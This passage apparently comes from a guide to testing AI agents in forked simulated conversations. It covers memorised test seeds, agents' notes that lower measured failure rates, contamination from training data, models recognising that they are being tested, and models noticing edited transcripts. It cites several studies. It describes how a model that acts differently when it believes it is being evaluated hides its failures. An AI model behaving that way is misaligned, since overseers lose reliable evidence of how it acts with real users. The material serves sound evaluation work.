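After a repair, rerunning the old seed shows whether the repair works in the conversation that exposed the fault, but only new seeds can show whether it works elsewhere. A developer who keeps adjusting the agent until it passes the scoring seeds is using them as practice material.

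Comparing results on published and new seeds can also reveal memorisation. Suppose an agent follows the refund rule in 90% of 200 conversations made from published seeds, but in only 70% of 200 made from new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.09/200 + 0.21/200), or 3.9 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison works only if the same program generates both sets, because otherwise the new conversations may be harder.

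Picking the best of several versions creates a similar problem, because its score probably reflects some luck. Ecoffet and colleagues chose the best version of each network using 100 test games per version, then reported its score on 1,000 new games.

Fresh seeds change only what the designers have made random. If the customer always threatens to complain in the fourth message, an agent trained on thousands of seeds can learn to expect the threat there. Machado and colleagues recommend the stricter practice of adjusting methods on one set of games and reporting results on another. Similarly, an agent trained in the lamp shop could be tested in a shop with different products, tools and refund rules.

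To compare two agents, the tester can give both the same new seeds, as in the method of common random numbers.

### What a reset leaves in the agent

#### Notes from earlier runs

Resetting the shop does not erase what the agent has stored elsewhere. Irpan describes a simple example of this in an algorithm that played *Ms. Pac-Man*. Whenever it completed a level, it saved its moves and replayed them the next time it met that level. It scored about 1 million points with this method and about 25,000 without it. The human record was 266,330.

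A language-model agent can gain a similar advantage from a file of notes. Suppose the lamp-shop agent gives in to the threat in 30% of forks. After the tenth fork, it writes down that this customer never complains, and its failure rate drops to 5%. In 100 forks, the tester would expect three forbidden refunds from the first ten and 4.5 from the other 90, and so would estimate a failure rate of 7.5%, although the agent still gives in to a new customer 30% of the time.

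Alternating forks with and without the threat does not solve this, because both kinds read the same notes. Alternating them can even hide the effect of the threat, since an agent that expects no complaint may respond to both versions the same way. The forks are also no longer independent, so the usual standard error is wrong. A failure rate that changes between the early and late forks is one warning sign.

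Premise 4 holds again if the snapshot includes the agent's notes. If the agent normally works with months of notes about customers, erasing them all would mean testing an agent that nobody uses. If a provider stores the notes where the tester can't restore them, the tester can use a separate account for each fork and copy the same starting notes into each.

#### Tests in the training data

A reset can't remove what a model learned about the test in training, because that knowledge is in its weights. For example, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in training.

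This kind of memory is the same in every fork, so the forks remain comparable. But it can mislead a tester looking for the cause of a failure or success. If an agent remembers the accepted repair for a coding problem, it may write that repair even after the tester removes the file that explains the fault. The tester might then conclude that the file doesn't matter, although an agent new to the problem would need it. The first half of premise 4 holds, but the second half does not, because the agent recognises the test. Premise 5 is also doubtful, since users bring problems that the model has never seen.

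Publishing a test makes an agent more likely to memorise or recognise it, but other laboratories need the test to check the results. For a simulated world, the designers can publish the program that generates it and keep the seeds used for scoring secret until after the test. This hides the details of each world, but an agent could still learn the general pattern.

### Recognising that a situation is a test

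A model may also recognise a test it has never seen, perhaps because a customer's story is too neat or a company has no history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues note in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that earlier research has documented this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in leading models. Recognition spoils a comparison only when the model also behaves differently.

Suppose the lamp-shop agent never breaks the rule when it believes the customer is fictional, but otherwise breaks it 30% of the time with the threat and 10% without it. If it recognises the test in half of the forks with the threat and half of those without it, the observed rates are 15% and 5%. The tester underestimates the effect but still sees that the threat makes forbidden refunds more common.

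The threat might also make the conversation look staged. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise the test, and does so in 30% of those forks with the threat and 10% without it. If it recognises the test in 70% of all forks with the threat and 10% of those without it, the observed rate of misbehaviour is 9% in both cases (0.3 × 30% and 0.9 × 10%). The threat appears harmless, and running more forks would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

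Wang and colleagues measured a related kind of recognition in a safety test that starts with an invented transcript in which the model has already begun to do something seriously harmful. The test checks whether the model continues. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages itself. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said it had not. If such a model refuses to continue, the refusal may be weak evidence of how it would act if it had really begun the harmful action itself.

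The 88% figure has no proper control, because models rarely produce such extreme misbehaviour on their own. The researchers therefore could not check how often Opus 4.5 would disown harmful messages it really had written. The figure also does not show that recognition changed the model's behaviour, because the model was asked after it had continued the transcript.

### Noticing that someone has edited the history

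Testers also edit histories to find out why an agent failed, and this works best if the agent treats the new text as its own. Wang and colleagues studied this using harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose independent or blockbuster video games. They wrote 1,527 questions, rephrased each one seven times, and kept those on which the model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text arguing for one option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

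The researchers measured detection, meaning that the model, when asked, identified some of its earlier text as not its own, and resistance, meaning that its final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. When the inserted text opposed its usual preference, Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and it never misidentified its own text as inserted. When asked in the most revealing way, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

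Detection and resistance often came apart. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Place of the inserted text | Detected it but went along | Did not report it but resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

A tester therefore can't rule out a problem by asking the model whether it noticed the edit. Resistance doesn't prove that the model noticed, because it may simply disagree with what it reads. All eight models in the main experiment resisted much more often when the inserted text opposed their usual preference than when it supported it. Further experiments suggested that an unfamiliar style mainly affects whether a model notices the edit, and an unfamiliar opinion mainly affects whether it resists.

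In longer agent transcripts, some of the apparent recognition came from the testing software, which added hidden formatting tags when it reloaded messages by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign that the text was not its own, and removing them changed the results considerably. Testers should therefore compare the exact text sent to the model before and after restoring a conversation, including the parts that a normal display hides. Other answers had little to do with who wrote the transcript. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding transcripts, while GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim a transcript if the task had succeeded.

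An edit may also affect a model that shows no sign of noticing it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and grows as the probabilities spread out. They gave five models the same 20 prompts and had each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion weights and was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in models with about 70 billion.

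For a choice between two tokens, changing the probabilities from 98% and 2% to 90% and 10% raises the entropy by about 0.23 nats. If the less likely token led to a forbidden refund, foreign text could make refunds five times as common, whatever its content. This is only an illustration, because G. and Lindsey measured averages over whole texts, not agents' decisions. They also found that models use different mechanisms for reacting to foreign text in this way and for reporting that someone has inserted text, which is another reason not to rely on the model's own report.

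Foreign text is a problem for control forks because an unedited control contains only the agent's own words, while the edited fork also contains someone else's. The two therefore differ in more than the content of the edit, which breaks premise 2 as well as premise 4. Removing the customer's threat carries less risk, because the agent never wrote the customer's messages.

When the tester corrects one of the agent's own notes, they can add another control in which the same outside writer rewords the note without changing its meaning. Suppose forbidden refunds occur in 30% of forks with the original note, 24% with the reworded note and 10% with the corrected one. Correcting the note then accounts for about 14 points of the 20-point drop, and replacing the agent's wording accounts for the other six.
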